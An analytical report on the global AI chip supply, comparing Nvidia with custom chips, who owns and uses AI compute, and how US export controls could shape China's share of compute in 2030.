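Patel explained that Nvidia had committed much earlier than Google or Amazon. It was willing to sign non-cancellable orders, and perhaps to pay deposits. TSMC also checked whether the rest of the supply chain could support each customer's plans, and found that Nvidia had already secured memory and circuit boards. Some of Google's and Amazon's chips were running late, which made their forecasts less convincing.

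According to Patel, Google realized too late how many TPUs it would need. Its orders multiplied within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic. After its Gemini 3 model drew many new users, Google tried to order more, but TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Google had to fill some of its data centers with Nvidia GPUs, even though TPUs suited it better. Patel constructed this account from supply-chain data and described it as his own narrative.

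### Orders for TPUs and Trainium

The shortage that Patel described was mainly for 2026, and buyers have since signed very large orders for custom chips. Anthropic is the most important outside customer for TPUs:

- In December 2025, Broadcom named Anthropic as the buyer behind a $10 billion TPU order, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.
- In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take another 5 GW of TPU capacity from 2027, on top of more than 1 GW in 2026, according to a transcript of Broadcom's June earnings call on Moomoo.
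- In September, Tan expected Anthropic to deploy about 5 GW in 2027 and saw a further 10 GW after that.

OpenAI has a contract to deploy 1.3 GW of its own chips in 2027, as part of 10 GW by 2029. Meta plans 3 GW of its MTIA chips with Broadcom.

Companies disclose less about Trainium orders. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic is built around Trainium and already has about 1 GW running. DIGITIMES reports that AI developers and smaller cloud companies are renting more Trainium and TPU capacity.

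Air Street Press adds up the contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in gigawatts by July 2026.

| Contracted capacity | Nvidia | AMD | Custom or other non-Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 GW | 6 GW | 10 GW |
| Anthropic | 1 GW | – | 5 GW |

Custom chips make up about 47 percent of the combined 32 GW. This share may be too low because Anthropic has disclosed only part of its TPU and Trainium commitments in gigawatts. But most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, and these two companies use more custom chips than most buyers. Hyperscalers other than Google still rely mainly on Nvidia.

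Some of the orders also depend on financing that Broadcom helps to arrange. Millward reports that Broadcom worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on a plan to fund more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Broadcom is considering guarantees that would cover part of the loss if the hardware's resale value fell. If either developer's revenue disappointed, custom chip sales would be hurt more than Nvidia's, because Nvidia has many more customers.

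### Do the orders fit the available wafers?

Nvidia's 70 percent share is hard to reconcile with the custom-chip orders. Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips over two years and ties this to about 30 GW of capacity. A third of the revenue comes in the first year, which suggests about 10 GW in 2027. Counterpoint Research expects Broadcom to have 60 percent of the custom-chip market that year, so all custom chips would total about 17 GW.

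TSMC should make about 2.7 million 3 nm wafers in 2027. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 70 percent of them would be enough for 34 GW of Nvidia chips. Adding 17 GW of custom chips would bring the total to 51 GW before counting any from AMD, but TSMC's packaging plans allow only 46 GW. The custom chips would also need more than the remaining 0.8 million wafers if they use as many per gigawatt as Nvidia's Rubin chips do.

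Either Nvidia will get less than 70 percent, or some of the custom chips will arrive after 2027. DIGITIMES's forecast supports the first explanation, because 34 GW spread over 9.1 million Nvidia chips is 3.7 kilowatts each, nearly twice what a GPU in a GB200 server needs. But delays are likely too. Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" and was holding back its forecast partly because customers might not have data centers ready.

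If custom chips account for 17 GW of the 46 GW added in 2027, their share of new capacity would be 37 percent, near the low end of the range derived from DIGITIMES's forecast.

### From 2027 to the 2030 stock

If production follows TSMC's packaging plans, nearly 90 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2030 will date from 2028 or later, so the split in the 2030 stock will depend almost entirely on chips not yet made. If custom chips keep the 35 to 49 percent share of new compute estimated for 2027, they will have almost the same share of the stock. Nvidia would have about 44 to 55 percent, assuming that AMD also keeps its share. This leaves aside Chinese accelerators, some of which DIGITIMES may not count.

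Custom chips could take a larger share than that if Meta and Microsoft move more of their work to their own designs. Counterpoint Research expects Google's share of custom-chip shipments to fall from 64 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2027 as other companies catch up. The custom-chip share could be smaller if Nvidia again reserves supply earlier than its rivals. In March, Patel said that Nvidia had $90 billion of long-term contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

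The line between the two categories is also getting less clear, because some TPUs, such as those in Anthropic's data center, are not made for Google's own use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) still counts every TPU as Google's, but Epoch AI plans to revisit this as Broadcom sells TPUs to outside customers.

### What the split changes for the total

A shift to custom chips would change the total stock only slightly as long as chip supply is the tightest limit. Both kinds of chip draw on the same wafers, packaging and memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* shows, so an extra TPU mostly takes the place of a GPU. DIGITIMES expects the next shortages to be in HBM, glass cloth, package substrates and circuit boards, which both kinds of chip also need.

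The share of custom chips would affect the total compute stock if one kind of chip provided more compute from the same parts, but there is little sign of a large difference. TPUs sold in 2025 provide about 2.8 million H100e and used 81,000 to 96,000 CoWoS wafers, or 29 to 35 H100e per wafer. Nvidia's B300 provides about 40 per wafer, and the industry average is about 20, though older chips and unsold stock pulled that average down.

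Custom chips would add more compute if money became the limit. A complete data center with GB200 servers costs about $34,000 per H100e. Replacing Nvidia's B200 chips with TPUs at the price Google pays would save about $9,600 of that. If the custom share of new compute rose from 30 to 45 percent, the same budget would buy about 5 percent more compute. The gain would be smaller for buyers like Anthropic, because TPU sellers also charge a markup.

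TrendForce expects some custom chips to move to Intel's EMIB packaging, which would free TSMC's packaging lines for other chips. This would raise total chip supply only if there were also enough wafers and memory to match the extra packaging capacity.

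## Which companies are expected to control the compute?

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle own about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and will probably still own most of it in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none, but they rent more every year. If both meet their targets, they will use roughly 27 to 33 percent of the operating stock at the end of 2027, up from just under 20 percent two years earlier.

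### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. When Anthropic rents a TPU from Google, the chip counts towards Google's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, while OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

A company that rents chips controls them only while the contract lasts. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need compute for competing products and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products.

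Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100e, or 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 35 percent of the world's compute for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together.

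In April 2025, Dean forecast how ownership would change by the end of 2027. The 2025 column uses Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Owner | End of 2024 (Dean's estimate) | End of 2025 (Epoch AI) | End of 2027 (Dean's forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | – | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% (implied) | – | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| A leading AI company with its own data centers | – | – | 6% |
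| Rest of the US, including Oracle | 18% | – | 9% |
| Rest of the world | 18% | – | 13% |

Google's share has risen instead of falling. Dean expected it to add 2.2 million H100e in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimates imply about 3.6 million. Dean's forecast of 1.6 million for Meta was close to the actual 1.5 million. Dean forecast 1.3 million for xAI, but its Colossus data centers grew by only about 0.4 million.

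Dean also expected the leading AI company to start building its own data centers in late 2026. Anthropic has started a similar program, Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and has partners run them in dedicated buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

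The chip leases run for five years. If chips last four to six years, Anthropic will control them for most or all of their useful lives without owning them. Ownership figures will therefore increasingly understate how much compute it controls.

### How much do the leading developers use?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of it. In September, Epoch AI published estimates for each. The table shows these as shares of the 16 million H100e probably running at the time.

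| Developer | Use at end of 2025 (million H100e, 90% interval) | Share of operating stock | Dean's forecast for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 12% |
| Total | 6.1 | 38% | 65% |

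If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e, which is still under half of the compute running. The share could reach about half if chips took two quarters to install, because only 12 million H100e would then have been running. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, since Epoch AI bases them on the chips the parent companies bought.

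The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. It comes from the company's own power figures, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million. Anthropic's is weaker because it relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put its rival's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper custom chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

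The DeepMind figure depends on how Google divides its AI compute. Google has disclosed that about half goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the rest, or 46 percent overall. Meta's figure also depends on an uncertain split, because systems that recommend posts and ads use perhaps half of its chips.

Dean's forecast that the leading developers would take a much larger share looks right so far. Dean put the five developers' combined share at about 21 percent at the end of 2024. Steady growth to the forecast 65 percent would have raised it to 31 percent a year later, somewhat below Epoch AI's figure of 38 percent. Their combined compute grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Anthropic's compute grew fastest, at 5.7-fold.

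### xAI rents out its chips

Dean assumed that xAI would use all the chips it owned. SpaceX has since acquired xAI and rents many of those chips to competitors. In May 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data center (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October, and the startup Reflection AI took a smaller amount of compute.

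Anthropic then signed further deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion in total through 2029. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Anthropic pays the same price per H100e as Google, that is enough for about 0.9 million H100e, or nearly 80 percent of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would give SpaceX about 2.1 million in the two data centers. The rentals to the three tenants would leave xAI with around 0.8 million, or 2 percent of the world's operating stock. To reach the 12 percent that Dean forecast for the end of 2027, SpaceX would have to end the rentals and expand enormously.

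Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end the rentals with 90 days' notice, which can be given from January 2027 under one agreement and from March under the other. Anthropic could therefore lose this capacity by the end of May 2027, before much of its longer-term capacity is ready.

Taking compute from other users is also expensive. Google's deal comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the GPUs are Blackwells, while three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025.

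### How long can their share keep rising?

Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, so their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five years. The table also includes two slower growth rates for the world's compute stock.

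| Years from start | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.5x | World grows 2.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% | Over 100% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% | – |
| 5 | 84% | – | – |

At 2.3x annual growth, the two companies would need more than all the world's compute within three years. Even the 3x column is unrealistic for 2030, because tripling every year from 16 million H100e would give 3.9 billion at the end of that year, about three times the highest of the main forecasts.

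The leading developers' share of global compute is limited to well below 100 percent because Google and Meta need chips for search and advertising, other customers hold long-term cloud contracts, and rival developers also want to expand. If the compute of all five leading developers grew a third faster than the world's, their combined share would rise from 38 to 80 percent in about two and a half years.

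A developer's compute equals the world's stock multiplied by the developer's share of it, so once that share stops rising, the developer's compute can grow only as fast as the stock. If TSMC's packaging plans are extrapolated to 2030, the stock would roughly double that year. With a constant share, OpenAI's compute would also roughly double, instead of quadrupling as it did in 2024 and 2025.

If the world has 1 billion H100e at the end of 2030 and OpenAI and Anthropic use half of it, their combined compute would have grown about 2.8x a year since 2025. Sustaining 4x a year would require 3 billion H100e for the two companies alone.

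The developers can raise total production somewhat by ordering early, since suppliers expand when customers commit to buying. But new fabs take years to build, and sustaining 4x growth would soon require more capex than companies can afford.

### Contracts and targets for 2027 and later

Most of the capacity in this table did not exist when the companies announced it or the press reported it.

| Company | Date | Capacity | Status |
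|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW, up from 1.9 GW in 2025 | Internal forecast |
| OpenAI | Various | 26 GW | Contracts disclosed by July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 5 GW, up from 1.4 GW in 2025 | Target |
| Anthropic | 2027 | 9.5 GW | Target |
| Anthropic | 2028 | Over 15 GW | Target |
| Anthropic | From 2027 | Up to 2 GW of AMD chips | Contract |
| Anthropic | 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion of TPU compute | Estimate in its prospectus |

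Parekh (2026) gives Anthropic's yearly targets in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, drawing on reporting by The Information. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* reports the AMD deal. The deal's 2 GW probably counts towards the yearly targets, so adding it would count it twice.

If OpenAI's forecast means 12 GW, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have 21.5 GW at the end of 2027. The world's operating chips would by then need roughly 65 to 80 GW of IT power, depending on whether money or packaging limits chip sales that year. The two companies would therefore use 27 to 33 percent of that power, close to the 31 percent that Dean forecast. But Dean expected OpenAI to have nearly twice as much as Anthropic, while the companies' targets are much closer together.

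Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary. Forlini gives $542 to $567 billion, while Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives about $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the prospectus reports several overlapping measures, such as purchase commitments and leases, and leaves the total blank.

About $214 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, so this uncertainty affects its 2028 target far more than its 2027 target.

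Anthropic's longer-term compute contracts should cost about $46 billion in the year to September 2027, and SpaceX's capacity could add as much as $37 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year, so it needs revenue to keep growing quickly or investors to cover the difference. If money ran short, it could cut research and training first, since it spent less than a third of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers.

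OpenAI's contracts look less certain than Anthropic's because OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in the autumn of 2026. Air Street Press also found that, by July, companies had installed just under 5 percent of the GB200 and GB300 GPUs in the projects it tracked. That figure is probably too low, because Air Street Press lists about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as still being installed, while Epoch AI estimates that they had been running since October 2025.

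If OpenAI and Anthropic get everything in the table, they would have 26 GW and 15 GW, or 41 GW together. The AI Futures Project forecasts 300 GW for 2030 including overhead, which corresponds to about 215 to 250 GW of IT power. The two companies' 41 GW would be 16 to 19 percent of that, about the same share as they had at the end of 2025.

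## How would different export-control regimes change national shares in 2030?

China would have roughly 2 to 4 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2030 if the United States and its allies denied it both AI chips and the tools to make them. If Chinese companies could buy chips freely, the share might be 11 to 27 percent. These shares are measured in H100e, and China's share is larger in gigawatts because its own chips need more power for the same speed.

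### The rules in December 2026

Since October 2022, the US has banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. In January 2026, it began to license some older chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. China also had to approve the imports, and the first H200s arrived only in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At $25,000 each, those sales amount to about 100,000 chips.

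A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters need a license to supply any data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold for "significant" that works out to only about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying US companies. It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

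### Shares in gigawatts and in H100e

Europe 2031 forecasts regional shares of the 370 GW it expects worldwide in 2031. In the alternative scenario, Europe sets out to triple its share, and most of the extra capacity opens in 2030 and 2031. The world total stays the same because chip factories are already producing nearly all they can.

| Region | Default, share of GW | Europe reaches 15%, share of GW | Default, approximate share of H100e |
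|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 60% | 76% |
| China | 15% | 13.5% | 7% |
| Other countries | 11% | Slightly less | 12% |
| Europe | 5% | 15% | 5% |

The last column is a conversion based on China's present shares, which Europe 2031 puts at about 11 percent of gigawatts and 5 percent of H100e. These shares imply that a gigawatt in China holds about 40 percent as much compute as a gigawatt elsewhere. If that figure fell to 20 percent, China's 15 percent of the gigawatts in 2031 would hold 3 to 4 percent of the compute.

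A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia suggests that the gap will widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Blurred fan blades, water vapor and parked cars help show which buildings are running. The site had 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power, or 0.48 million H100e per gigawatt, which is about 40 percent of what Nvidia's GB200 servers provide.

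Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028. The last building, with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, would add about 37,000 H100e and use 135 MW, which is less compute per megawatt than the older buildings have. Even then, the site would have about a seventh of the compute planned for OpenAI's data center in Abilene.

Europe's default share looks optimistic for the next few years. Europe 2031 projects that the continent will have around 2 GW at the end of 2026, only about 3 percent of the world total if that total doubles this year. Europe's capacity would have to grow more than fivefold in two years to reach the 8 percent that Europe 2031 projects for 2028. The paper's projection of almost 21 GW for 2031 assumes that developers build most of the projects they have announced. France would have 37 percent of that capacity.

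### What limits Chinese production

Chinese companies design AI chips that are useful but slow, and they can't make many of them. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, would make 1.5 million chips that year, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The difference is far greater in H100e, with 0.88 million for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on China's AI chip production for now. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM, originally about 13 million stacks, to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 therefore use a slower kind of memory, which suits processing a prompt but not generating the response, when the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly.

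China also has no EUV machines, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's processor dies, has to use older lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV-class machines until after 2030.

Low yields make the problem worse, especially for large dies. If 70 percent of SMIC's small phone dies work, only 12 percent of dies near the maximum size would work at the same defect rate, according to Epoch AI. Huawei seems to have responded by shrinking its dies, from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to 400 mm² in the 950. About 35 percent of the smaller dies would work at that defect rate.

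Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors, assuming Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it makes nearly 200 times as much compute.
- In 2028, it has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it makes about 100 times as much.

More memory will therefore help China less than it seems, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's, rather than 1 percent, if measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for answering users' requests.

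Other forecasts of Huawei's output are in the same range. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, assumed 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and doubled both figures for a high case. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, averaged several estimates to get the equivalent of 390,000 H200s for 2026. An H200 counts as one H100e. The table converts McGuire's chips at 0.76 H100e for a 910C and 0.5 for a 950.

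| Huawei's output (million H100e a year) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS average | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| McGuire, median | 0.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| McGuire, high | 1.3 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 | – | Just under 1 | 12–18 (optimistic) |

The optimistic 2030 figure assumes that China's memory makers use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase at CXMT reasonable, and that increase would bring Huawei's output to about 7 to 10 million H100e.

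### From exports to a national share

The calculation is simple:

China's share of yearly flow = (domestic production + imports) ÷ world production

Suppose the world makes 40 million H100e in a year, including 1 million in China. With no imports, China gets 2.5 percent of that year's output. Importing another 1 million H100e would raise its share to 5 percent.

World production of AI computing power may shrink slightly if Nvidia makes older chips for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that if memory supply can't expand, every 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. Other buyers would then lose 1.7 times the processing power of each H200 exported.

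A single year of exports matters much less for the 2030 stock. If the world reaches 1 billion H100e, as TSMC's packaging plans would allow, 1 million H100e exported to China in 2026 would be 0.1 percent of that total. The chips China can buy from 2028 to 2030 will matter far more, because most of the 2030 stock will be made in those years.

China's starting share is higher if smuggled chips are counted. Europe 2031's figure, 5 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025, excludes them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 8 percent, or 1.7 million H100e. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis now estimates that over 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which is at least 1 million H100e if the figure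 refers to IT power.

### Four regimes

Under strict denial, with no exports or smuggling, China would depend on its own chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that the US would then get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China, leaving China with 2 to 5 percent of the two countries' combined total. The estimate assumes that the US and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking tools.

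Strict denial would leave China with about 20 to 40 million H100e by 2030. This assumes that Huawei makes 65 percent of China's AI compute, the share of CXMT's memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to get in 2028. Chinese companies together would then make about 10 to 28 million H100e in 2030, and most of the rest of the stock would date from 2029 or earlier years with much lower output. Spending forecasts suggest the low end of the range. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a projection of $67 billion for China's AI chip market in 2030. At the usual rate of improvement, that would buy only 5 to 11 million H100e, though it would buy more if prices per H100e fell 30 percent faster than performance-adjusted costs do today.

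Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking tools. It would cover the immersion deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC relies on, and support for those already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Losing support for existing machines could push Chinese output below the range above.

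Licensed sales of older chips could double or triple China's supply in the short term. The January 2026 rule capped exports at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice CNAS's estimate of Huawei's output. McGuire examined a scenario in which China bought 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, and found that the first year's purchases alone would give China more compute than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales have been much lower, at about 100,000 in the only quarter for which Nvidia gave a figure.

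The effect on national shares in 2030 depends on whether the rules allow sales of newer chips as those chips age. If China could buy 900,000 chips a year from 2027, starting with H200s and moving up to Rubin by 2030, it would gain about 11 million H100e. At McGuire's figure of 4.5 million chips a year, it would gain 54 million.

Unrestricted chip sales to China would change the balance most. The Institute for Progress found that unlimited H200 exports would cut the US advantage in 2026 compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how far US companies used Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues found that sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell, would lead to anything from a fourfold US advantage to a slight Chinese lead.

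A Chinese lead looks implausible given how little Chinese companies spend. McGuire notes that in late 2025, US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. At that ratio, China would buy about 10 percent of the chips. But Chinese companies spend little partly because they can't get chips. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so 25 percent is a reasonable upper estimate of its share.

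Looser limits on chipmaking tools would take longer to have an effect, and forecasters have studied them less. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. If all of them went to Ascend 950s and 35 percent of the dies worked, SMIC could supply about 24 million chips a year, or 12 million H100e. Memory supply would limit output to a small fraction of that, so better access to memory equipment would help China more at first than better access to lithography. EUV machines would help little before 2030, because SMIC would have to build fabs around them and learn to use them.

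The table gives a rough estimate for each regime, based on the assumptions that factories outside China make 1 billion H100e by the end of 2030 and that the US gets 81 percent of the compute China doesn't get, as in Europe 2031's default.

| Regime | Assumption | China's stock (million H100e) | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict denial | Chinese-made chips only | 20–40 | 2–4% | 78–79% |
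| Licensed older chips | Also buys 0.9–4.5 million chips a year from 2027 | 31–94 | 3–9% | 74–79% |
| Open sales | Also buys 10–25% of foreign output from 2027 | 117–281 | 11–27% | 59–72% |
| Looser tool limits | Makes 12 million H100e a year from 2028, flat or doubling yearly | 40–88 | 4–8% | 75–78% |

China's own policy could matter as much as Washington's. Chinese regulators banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips in 2025, and most of the H200s that each company may buy must stay outside the mainland, James reports. Even if the United States allowed open sales, Beijing could hold purchases well below 10 percent of foreign output to protect its own chipmakers.

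China's share would also be higher if other countries built less. If 600 million H100e were made outside China, China would hold 3 to 6 percent of the global stock under strict denial.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-supply?

Critics argue that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a reason to improve. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Bernstein analysts thought Nvidia's share could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, and TrendForce estimated that domestic suppliers would take about half of the high-end market in 2026. Both forecasts appear in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

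ASML makes the same argument about tools, saying that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest, since China accounts for about 20 percent of its sales this year. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from the state-run People's Daily Online.

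Market share is weak evidence here, because Chinese suppliers gain share whenever Nvidia sells less, even if they make no more chips. Output is a better measure, and Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, but much of that relied on foreign memory. If all 1.65 million Chinese chips had been as fast as Huawei's 910C, though many were slower, they would have provided about 1.3 million H100e, compared with the roughly 13 million H100e that chip companies sold worldwide in 2025.

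It is also unclear whether selling China more chips would slow the development of its own chip industry. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever the US does and can guarantee demand for domestic chips through subsidies and purchasing rules. China's bans on some Nvidia chips support this argument.

The critics have a stronger case on software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI companies keep finding faults in it. Export controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI thinks their feedback could improve Huawei's software in the same way. Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's engineers could not get a DeepSeek training run to finish on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

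Most of China's gains from making its own chips would come too late to affect the 2030 stock much. Huawei plans to stack processor dies to make up for SMIC's older process, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Controls could therefore keep China's share low in 2030 and still leave the country with a stronger chip industry in 2035.

### Gulf and Indian projects

Developers have announced several very large data centers outside the US, China and Europe. Europe 2031 lists 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 5 GW in India, along with projects in South Korea, Canada and Brazil. If they all opened by 2031, the two Gulf countries would have about 2.3 percent of the world's 370 GW and India about 1.4 percent. Europe 2031 describes these projects as riskier than those in the US or Europe.

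Even small deliveries can be large relative to China's AI chip production. By McGuire's estimate, the 35,000 GB300 chips that the US planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025 had half the total processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made that year.

US export policy affects these countries too, because nearly all their chips would come from US designers. The November 2026 rule restored license requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also added five countries to the group, including Brazil, which has 2.5 GW of announced projects. The rule exempts qualifying US buyers in those five countries, so a US company can build there more easily than a local one.

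### Where chips stand and who owns them

A country can host chips without owning them. If Microsoft builds a data center in Norway, the compute counts toward Norway's share by location and the US share by ownership. US hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, but some of it is in other countries.

Europe 2031 mixes location and ownership in its national shares. Its European figure covers data centers in Europe, whoever owns them, while China's present share comes from Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips. The US share is the remainder. The default forecast therefore understates the compute US companies would own in 2031, since they are likely to own part of the capacity in Europe and the Gulf.

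Each measure reflects a different kind of control. The owner decides who can use the chips, while the host government controls permits and the power supply. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would also be more cautious about cutting off a region's access to AI if that region hosted a large share of the world's compute.

Chinese companies also use chips located abroad and owned by others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China needs about 2.8 million H100e to meet its demand, nearly the same as its separate count of the supply available to China. The demand estimate is about 1 million more than the 1.7 million H100e China probably owned at the end of 2025. Rented chips could explain the difference, though the estimates may refer to different dates.

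The November rule targets this rented compute. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that the rule has delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It expects that Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and serving users from abroad, which would put more of the most demanding work on the chips they own.
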